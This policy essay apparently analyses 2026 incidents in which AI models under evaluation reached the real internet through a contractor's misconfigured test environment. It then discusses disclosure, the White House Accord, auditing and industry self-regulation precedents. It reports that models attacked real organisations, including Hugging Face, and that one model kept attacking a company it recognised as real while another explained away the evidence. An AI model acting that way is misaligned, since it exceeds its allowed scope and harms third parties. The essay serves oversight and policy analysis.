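Irregular gave its own explanation on August 14 in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but in this case it missed a little-known website. Models went after real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Such cases are hard to spot because the model is supposed to attack something, so ordinary security software flags even its permitted actions as suspicious. Irregular also works quickly, typically finishing an evaluation within 48 to 72 hours.

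Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's set-up with the customer in writing and wants evaluators to recheck fictional names before every run. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had corrected the configuration error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. All of this is Irregular's own account, and neither source mentions an outside check.

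Irregular also did not say how many incidents there were, as the cybersecurity news site The Record points out, so a customer cannot tell whether it has dealt with every case. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic had described three different scenarios in its first three incidents. The Record also quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who saw "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account.

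Irregular had to fix the network settings because only it could correct them for all its customers at once. But each developer was responsible for its own model and for checking the conditions the model ran under. Anthropic wrote the instruction that told Claude it had no internet access, and it could have read its transcripts months earlier. Anthropic accepted this and wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

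Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would show something about what the models can do. Irregular similarly thought that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real, and Mythos 5 explained away the evidence it saw. If Anthropic had accepted the supplier's explanation as complete, it would have had little reason to run the tests that exposed these faults, which could matter again if a different contractor leaves a connection open.

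### How the warning spread

Irregular warned the other companies before the end of July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's statement. Another evaluator, METR (2026), reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

Much of this depended on OpenAI's decision to disclose publicly what had happened. None of the four developers had reported noticing the fault before then, although it had affected Anthropic's tests since January. If Anthropic or Irregular had caught the January incident at the time, Irregular could probably have closed the connection before Gemini's tests in May.

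By late July, Irregular knew that the same fault had affected several competing companies, which none of them could have seen from its own records. But it let each customer decide when to tell the public. In its August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google, which Irregular later included among the affected companies, had not commented and would not for another five weeks. Readers in August could reasonably have thought the list of affected developers was complete. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* gave a clue by pointing out that Irregular's website named Google as a customer.

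StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* puts Irregular's staff at about 35. The company depends on AI developers for work, so it could hardly expose one of them without alarming the others. It would help if every testing contract required the supplier to tell all its customers about a shared fault within a few days and publish a description by a fixed date, without naming anyone. The description would cover the faulty setting, the repair and the number of customers affected, none of which need reveal anything about an unreleased model.

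Irregular has called for clearer ways for organisations to share information, including a pre-agreed framework for handing over evidence such as transcripts. It has also promised a white paper on safe testing. Anthropic's rules for testers are already public, so other developers could adopt them. For now, they apply only to tests of Anthropic's models, and a contractor could run a competitor's tests under looser rules.

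### What disclosure cost and gained

Because of its candour, Anthropic had to answer detailed questions from Congress and admit in September that its July account was partly wrong. The pauses also slowed some of its work, though it would have needed much of that time for repairs even if it had told nobody. The disclosures also helped, because it found the fourth incident while preparing records for an outside investigator. Anthropic still planned to sell shares to the public, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the offering could be the largest ever. Nobody knows whether investors would have paid more without the disclosures.

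Google avoided public questions for seven weeks. When its incidents became public, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. Google then had to defend its silence as well as the intrusions. For Meta, the main documented consequence is its promise of a retrospective, which gives outsiders something specific to ask for.

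Google's decision not to publicize its incidents probably did it less harm in the short run than disclosure would have. Casar could ask Anthropic precise questions because Anthropic had published its dates, its number of test runs and its models' reasoning. Google gave its critics much less information, and by the time it confirmed the incidents, three other companies had already drawn most of the attention. A developer concerned only with its reputation might conclude that it should tell the victims, fix the problem and say nothing more. Google would probably have kept its incidents private if the Journal had not asked about them.

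## What competing companies promise one another: the White House Accord and the calls for a slower pace

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after Google confirmed its intrusions, the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page promise at the White House. Models from all four companies had broken into other organisations. Elon Musk signed for xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's new term for AI. The companies promise to monitor their models, bring in outside auditors and fix the problems they find. But they are competitors, and each has to decide how much time and money to spend on repairs without being sure the others will do the same.

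### What the six companies signed

The Accord describes four layers of "controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Administration officials met the six companies on December 3 to agree on dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

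| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that any issues are remediated | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
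| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports and ensure that issues are remediated | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

None of these deadlines concerns a known fault, so a company could meet them all without fixing anything that went wrong in the summer. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check.

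The signers did not define "remediated", the key term for repairs, so a company could apply it to a repair that nobody has tested. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses the controls but doesn't have to retest repairs, though a thorough auditor probably would.

Nobody outside the companies has the job of enforcing the promises. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or require the auditor's findings to be published. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

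On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the force is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Officials can ask the companies about their progress, as they did in December. A company that missed a deadline or ignored its auditor would not break the law by that alone, although a regulator might accuse it of deceiving consumers with a false promise.

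Still, the Accord was a change of policy for the administration. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), but Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The signers themselves wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

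### The calls for a slower pace

Senior employees of several leading AI companies had already asked for more than audits in July 2026, when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

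Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the argument on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what badly aligned agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his warning that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, though he did not ask for a halt, and thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

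Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the company follows its stated practices. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

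The first step is the most directly relevant to repairs, because an evaluator who works inside a company can check whether it has made a promised change. Limits on the rate of progress would be much harder to check. Amodei compared his "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to SALT, the Cold War arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

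Amodei's rivals replied the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, although OpenAI's November agreements gave evaluators much less access than an employee has. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan, and Musk's did not commit him to any particular measure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. But ETV Bharat reported on September 15 that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

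Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Within three weeks of the essay, Trump had dined privately with Amodei, said Amodei had "been fantastic" and signed the Accord with him. The Accord includes a weaker version of Amodei's first step, an outside auditor, and a promise to meet regularly about standards, but it doesn't limit the pace of development.

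Amodei published a second essay on November 30 that set out five principles for AI legislation, again including a speed limit. In a post reproduced by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, so the delay was a larger step than the partial pauses of August.

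### How earlier promises fared

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained a similar set of promises, which 16 companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 against the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

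These scores measure public disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit, so a zero doesn't mean the weights are easy to steal. A company can also earn credit for describing good practices that its staff don't follow. OpenAI's first place in 2025 didn't indicate what its agents would do the following summer. The study is therefore weak evidence about security, but good evidence that most of the signers gave the public no way to tell whether they had kept their promise. The Accord could have the same problem, since it doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

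Anthropic had gone further than the 2023 commitments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published that year, it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. As Semafor and Transformer reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

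Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

The argument about rivals is plausible, and the signers of the July letter described the same pressure. But a pledge that lapses when a competitor is close protects least when competition is most intense, which is when a developer is most likely to skip a repair. If Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety, concluded it could not promise to stop alone, its rivals are unlikely to make and keep such a promise.

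### Why a company might leave a fault alone

An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Two rival developers, A and B, have the same fault in their test environments. Repairing it costs a company 4 in staff time and delayed training, and saves it 6 in expected losses from a future incident. If only one company repairs the fault, it also loses 6 in competitive advantages, such as customers or a research lead, and its rival gains 6.

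If both companies repair, each saves 6 and spends 4, so each ends up 2 better off and neither falls behind the other. If neither repairs, nothing changes. If only A repairs, it saves 6 but spends 4 and loses 6 to B, so A ends up 4 worse off and B 6 better off. The table shows A's results.

| | B repairs | B does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs | 2 | −4 |
| A does not repair | 6 | 0 |

If B repairs the fault, A gets 2 by repairing too or 6 by not repairing. If B doesn't repair, A gets −4 by repairing or 0 by not repairing. A is therefore 4 better off not repairing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so neither company repairs the fault and both end with 0, although each would have had 2 if both had repaired it. A promise to repair doesn't change this if a company can break it without penalty, because A gets its highest payoff by not repairing when B keeps its promise.

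A company would choose to fix the fault if the expected penalty for leaving it were above 4. If the overseer catches only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 20, because a 20% chance of paying 20 is an expected penalty of 4. If better access raised the chance of detection to 40%, a fine just above 10 would be enough. Giving evaluators good access can therefore make up for modest fines, but in this example detection changes nothing without a fine or other consequence.

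The example also assumes that a company bears all the harm from its own failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Suppose only half the expected loss of 6 falls on the company with the fault. Repairing the fault would then save that company 3 but cost it 4, so it would be worse off even if both companies made repairs, and neither would want an agreement to do so. Outsiders would still want the repair, since it prevents 6 of harm at a cost of 4. To make repair worthwhile for the company, the penalty would have to exceed 7, or 35 with a one-in-five chance of detection.

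It is also doubtful to assume that the two companies are equally strong, know all the figures, and choose only once, at the same time. Real developers face such choices repeatedly. Suppose A and B each repair every new fault for as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other skips one. A company that skips a repair gets 6 at once and nothing afterwards, whereas one that keeps repairing gets 2 each round. Repairing is then the better choice if the company values each round more than two-thirds as much as the one before it. But this works only if each company can see whether the other has made its repairs, and at present they can see very little of each other's internal work.

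The gain from getting ahead may also be smaller. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Depending on the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control, both players may race or both may pause. In a third case, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't. The example turns into that case if a company gains only 1, instead of 6, by being the only one that doesn't repair, perhaps because customers distrust it. A would then repair if it could be sure that B would, since 2 is better than 1. Reliable inspections could give it that assurance without fines.

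How much evaluators would help depends on why the AI companies aren't slowing down. Amodei's essay suggests he thinks the American companies mostly fear being the only one to slow down, in which case evaluators would help a lot. If each company would rather gain ground while the others slow down, evaluators would need a regulator's backing.

### Companies that paused alone

Three companies stopped work unilaterally in 2026, although the figures above imply that no company should. OpenAI paused training twice, Anthropic held back part of its training and later delayed pretraining, and Meta delayed Muse.

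Part of the explanation is that an incident raises the expected saving from a repair. A company gains by making a repair alone once that saving exceeds the cost of the repair plus the loss from falling behind competitors, which together come to 10 in the example. Before July, OpenAI may have thought an escape unlikely. After the intrusion it had a victim, questions from Congress and a model that might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, so the expected loss from another escape must have looked much larger.

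The companies probably also lost less ground by pausing than the example assumes. If a company that repairs alone loses only 1 in ground instead of 6, it comes out 1 ahead. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going in August, and Anthropic was holding back some of its training at about the same time. A two-week pause can be easier to recover from than a lost contract. A six-month pause might not be, and no frontier developer has tried one.

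Staff and customers can also reward a company for being careful. In his second essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited came because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

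Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but warns that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may give the reason that Anthropic likes to hear. Rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes events leave it no choice. Amodei gives no figures for the lost revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much restraint has cost Anthropic.

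Legal risk also pushes companies to fix known faults. A company that knows of a fault and does nothing may have its internal messages read out in court after the next incident. Ignoring a known fault could easily cost a company more than 4 in the example's terms, even without a new AI law.

All these pressures are strongest when outsiders know about the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after incidents that they had made public or were about to. Google, which kept its intrusions private, is not known to have paused. A company's reputation can't benefit from a repair that nobody hears about, or suffer from a fault that stays secret. The pauses therefore suggest that companies will sometimes make repairs alone after a public failure, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies do about faults the public doesn't know about.

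### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

A company that would be hurt by stopping alone might ask its rivals to stop too, but competition law makes such a deal risky. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money.

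The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors agreeing with one another to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

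The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers is a strong precedent for that point. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to poor and unsafe work. The court held that competitors cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

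The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that decides on its own to slow down hasn't made one. Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of an agreement, especially since one is three words long. A court may infer an agreement from companies' actions as well as their writing, so the regular meetings promised in the Accord could matter more than the posts of September 12. Crowell & Moring warn that the promise to meet may itself raise antitrust concerns.

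Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, another law firm's analysis, explains that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. For the joint research and standard-setting it covers, courts must weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, and participants who notify the government in advance face ordinary instead of triple damages. The act does not legalize a general agreement to slow down.

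Many agreements about repairs should be much safer. The companies that used Irregular could all promise to check that a test environment is offline before each test, and apart from the time the check takes, none would have to build fewer models or build them more slowly. They could also share a description of a common fault without exchanging release dates or prices. An agreement that no company may start a new training run until all have finished their repairs would be closer to the kind of restraint the plaintiffs describe.

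Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation to begin. Both can be right, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to limit the pace of development. A law that required every frontier developer to finish certain repairs before training would avoid most of this risk, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

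Critics also suspect that a slowdown would suit the companies proposing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would impose costs on newcomers that only large companies can bear. The worry is reasonable for limits on pace, which would tend to keep the leaders in front. It is a much weaker objection to a rule requiring developers to fix known faults and let someone check the fixes, especially if the rule applies only to companies training the most capable models.

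### Auditors paid by the companies they check

The Accord leaves each company to choose and pay its own auditor. National Law Review accepts that such an auditor can do a meaningful review, but says the system's credibility will depend on the scope of the audit and on safeguards for the auditor's independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit after quite different checks.

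Evidence from another industry suggests that this arrangement can produce false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

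AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than a pollution consultant in Gujarat, because large accounting and consulting firms rely on their reputation to keep many clients. But their fees can also be very large. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, an honest but damaging report could put a lot of future income at risk.

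Even if unpaid, an auditor who depends on a company for access, as METR did at OpenAI, has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one who depends on it for money.

A paid auditor's report is most believable when it makes a specific claim that someone else could test, for example that on a given date the auditor tried 40 known ways out of a sandbox and all 40 failed. If that claim were false, it could ruin the auditor if agents escaped by one of those routes the next week. Criticism of the client also deserves some trust, since the auditor had a reason to leave it out. General verdicts, such as that controls are "robust" or that a remaining risk is acceptable, deserve less weight because an auditor can soften them without writing anything plainly false.

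Checking whether controls are operating as intended, as the Accord provides, also doesn't establish whether what they are intended to do is enough. An honest auditor might have passed the detection system that raised OpenAI's June 27 alert, even though staff let the evaluation continue after the alert.

The six signers could borrow most of the Gujarat system without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the auditors, and have a second team retest a sample of the repairs the auditors had passed. A company could then no longer replace an auditor for reporting that a repair had failed.

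## When an industry polices itself: nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear utilities have paid for a common inspection body since 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Only one company's plant had failed, but the accident hurt every company that owned a reactor. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. President Carter's panel on the accident recommended an industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

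Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor, a policy professor on INPO's advisory board, explains the idea: the industry was only as viable as its worst performer, so each utility had an interest in how the others ran their plants.

### How INPO puts pressure on its members

INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They watch people at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They also check whether the plant has dealt with the findings of earlier visits, which METR had no right to do at OpenAI in the summer. At the end they present the results to the utility's chief executive. In the 1980s INPO also rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and poorly rated plants got extra visits.

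INPO kept the ratings from the public, but Rees describes meetings at which its president showed utility chief executives one another's ratings, with the companies' names. An executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues whose own reactors might close if his plant had an accident.

A poor record could also affect a utility's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor owners contribute to compensation if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own cover. The commentator Jack Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

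INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can do both. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the utilities oversee INPO but have given it ample authority to press individual members for change.

The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison.

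### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania are unusually well documented. On January 11, 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a confidential letter with a detailed chronology to the board of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it ended up in the agency's public files.

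In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found performance declining at the plant. They told the chief executive, James Everett, and his chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront or correct staff. The next inspection, a year later, went worse. On January 3, 1986, Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO put the plant in its lowest category. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert counts 431 shortfalls from that inspection and notes that some staff had been reading unauthorised material. Everett's managers reacted defensively, so Pate sent him a special letter and went to Philadelphia in April to see him privately.

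The NRC was also losing patience. *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memo by Gallo, lists serious enforcement actions at the plant going back to April 1981. In June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000, and in November its chairman spoke to Everett privately. The company drew up two improvement programmes, and INPO raised the plant's rating by one step after an inspection that October.

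In late 1986, managers hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers how the operators behaved, but the managers did not stop it, so the engineers went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, later attributed the order to the operators' inattentiveness and management's failure to correct it.

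The company's recovery plan dealt mainly with the operators. On August 28, Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. Executives still told the NRC's commissioners on September 14 that the problems lay mostly at the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quotes an NRC spokesman calling Zech's reply the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard him give. Pate said the company's chief operating officer saw the meeting as just another hurdle.

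INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again that autumn. Everett asked the visiting team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, after the chief operating officer had resisted, INPO read the interviews from the company's internal investigation, a seven-inch stack that nobody had analysed in writing. Witnesses described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and said that everyone there had once been asleep at the same time.

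Pate then wrote his letter to the board, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He recommended bringing in enough outside talent to change how headquarters worked. He also wanted the company to send copies of the letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that had asked for INPO's reports on the company's reactors as a condition of cover.

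On January 29, Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility. The company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work. By August it had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). INPO's letter may have hastened his predecessor's departure, but by then the shutdown had also given the board ample reason to act.

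### What INPO and the NRC each contributed

INPO identified the underlying problem at Peach Bottom, weak management at headquarters, more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down. INPO could speak frankly to the chief executive and then go to the board, but its confidential criticism brought only a slight improvement in that time. The NRC's earlier fine and private warnings had not been enough either. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the NRC, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, Pate's chronology doesn't support them, since he credits the engineers with alerting the NRC.

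The shutdown forced the company to respond, because an idle plant costs its owner money every day. It also let the NRC set conditions for the restart. Zech told the Senate in 1988 that when the agency closes a plant for safety reasons, it decides which corrective actions the owner must satisfactorily complete before reopening. After March 1987, INPO's role was to explain to the board why a plan aimed at the operators would not be enough. The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

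Pate objected to a common remedy in the company's plan, which was to add several groups of independent monitors. He warned that too many of them would undermine the managers who were supposed to be responsible. He thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. That may be true, but the engineers were also outsiders in the control room who exposed what INPO's periodic inspections had missed, and they could report it to an agency with the power to close the plant.

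### Responsible Care

The chemical industry set up its own programme, Responsible Care, after losing public trust. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

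Responsible Care required over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. According to King and Lenox, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

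King and Lenox's 2000 study tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected pollution from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate.

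Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industry. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Their results therefore don't establish that the program slowed members' improvement, but they give no sign that it helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that it might have made anyway.

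The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to join. A company that found its pollution hard to reduce might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise this objection and note that the output data King and Lenox used were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead predicted each plant's membership from the circumstances of other plants with the same owner, which should affect the company's decision to join but not that plant's pollution. They too found no reduction they could credit to membership, and in some calculations members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9% higher, relative to plant size, than that of comparable non-members.

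The programme may have prevented accidents, however. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three per 100 plants a year. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The results for accidents may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

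From 2005, members had to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

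| Study | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Pollution | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved more slowly, or no significant difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution | 2,735 plants, 1988–2001 | No reduction from membership |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Fewer accidents among members |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Pollution after certification | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect |
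| Li and colleagues | Accidents after certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant effect |

The last two studies could have missed a small effect, especially the one on accidents, which are rare. But certification may have changed little because the auditors checked compliance with a programme that set no target for emissions. A company can have an excellent procedure for reviewing its waste and still produce a lot of it. The audits planned under the White House Accord have a similar weakness.

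Responsible Care seems to have been better at protecting reputations than at reducing pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the industry formed Responsible Care. That harm had been one of the industry's main reasons to improve, so a programme that reduces it without reducing pollution leaves members with less reason to fix problems.

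### Competition and a shared reputation

The utilities that founded INPO had advantages that the chemical companies lacked. They seldom competed for customers, because most had a regional monopoly and state regulators set their prices. An engineer could tell another utility how to avoid an accident without his employer losing business. Sharing could also save money. INPO's executive vice-president, Jeff Place, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

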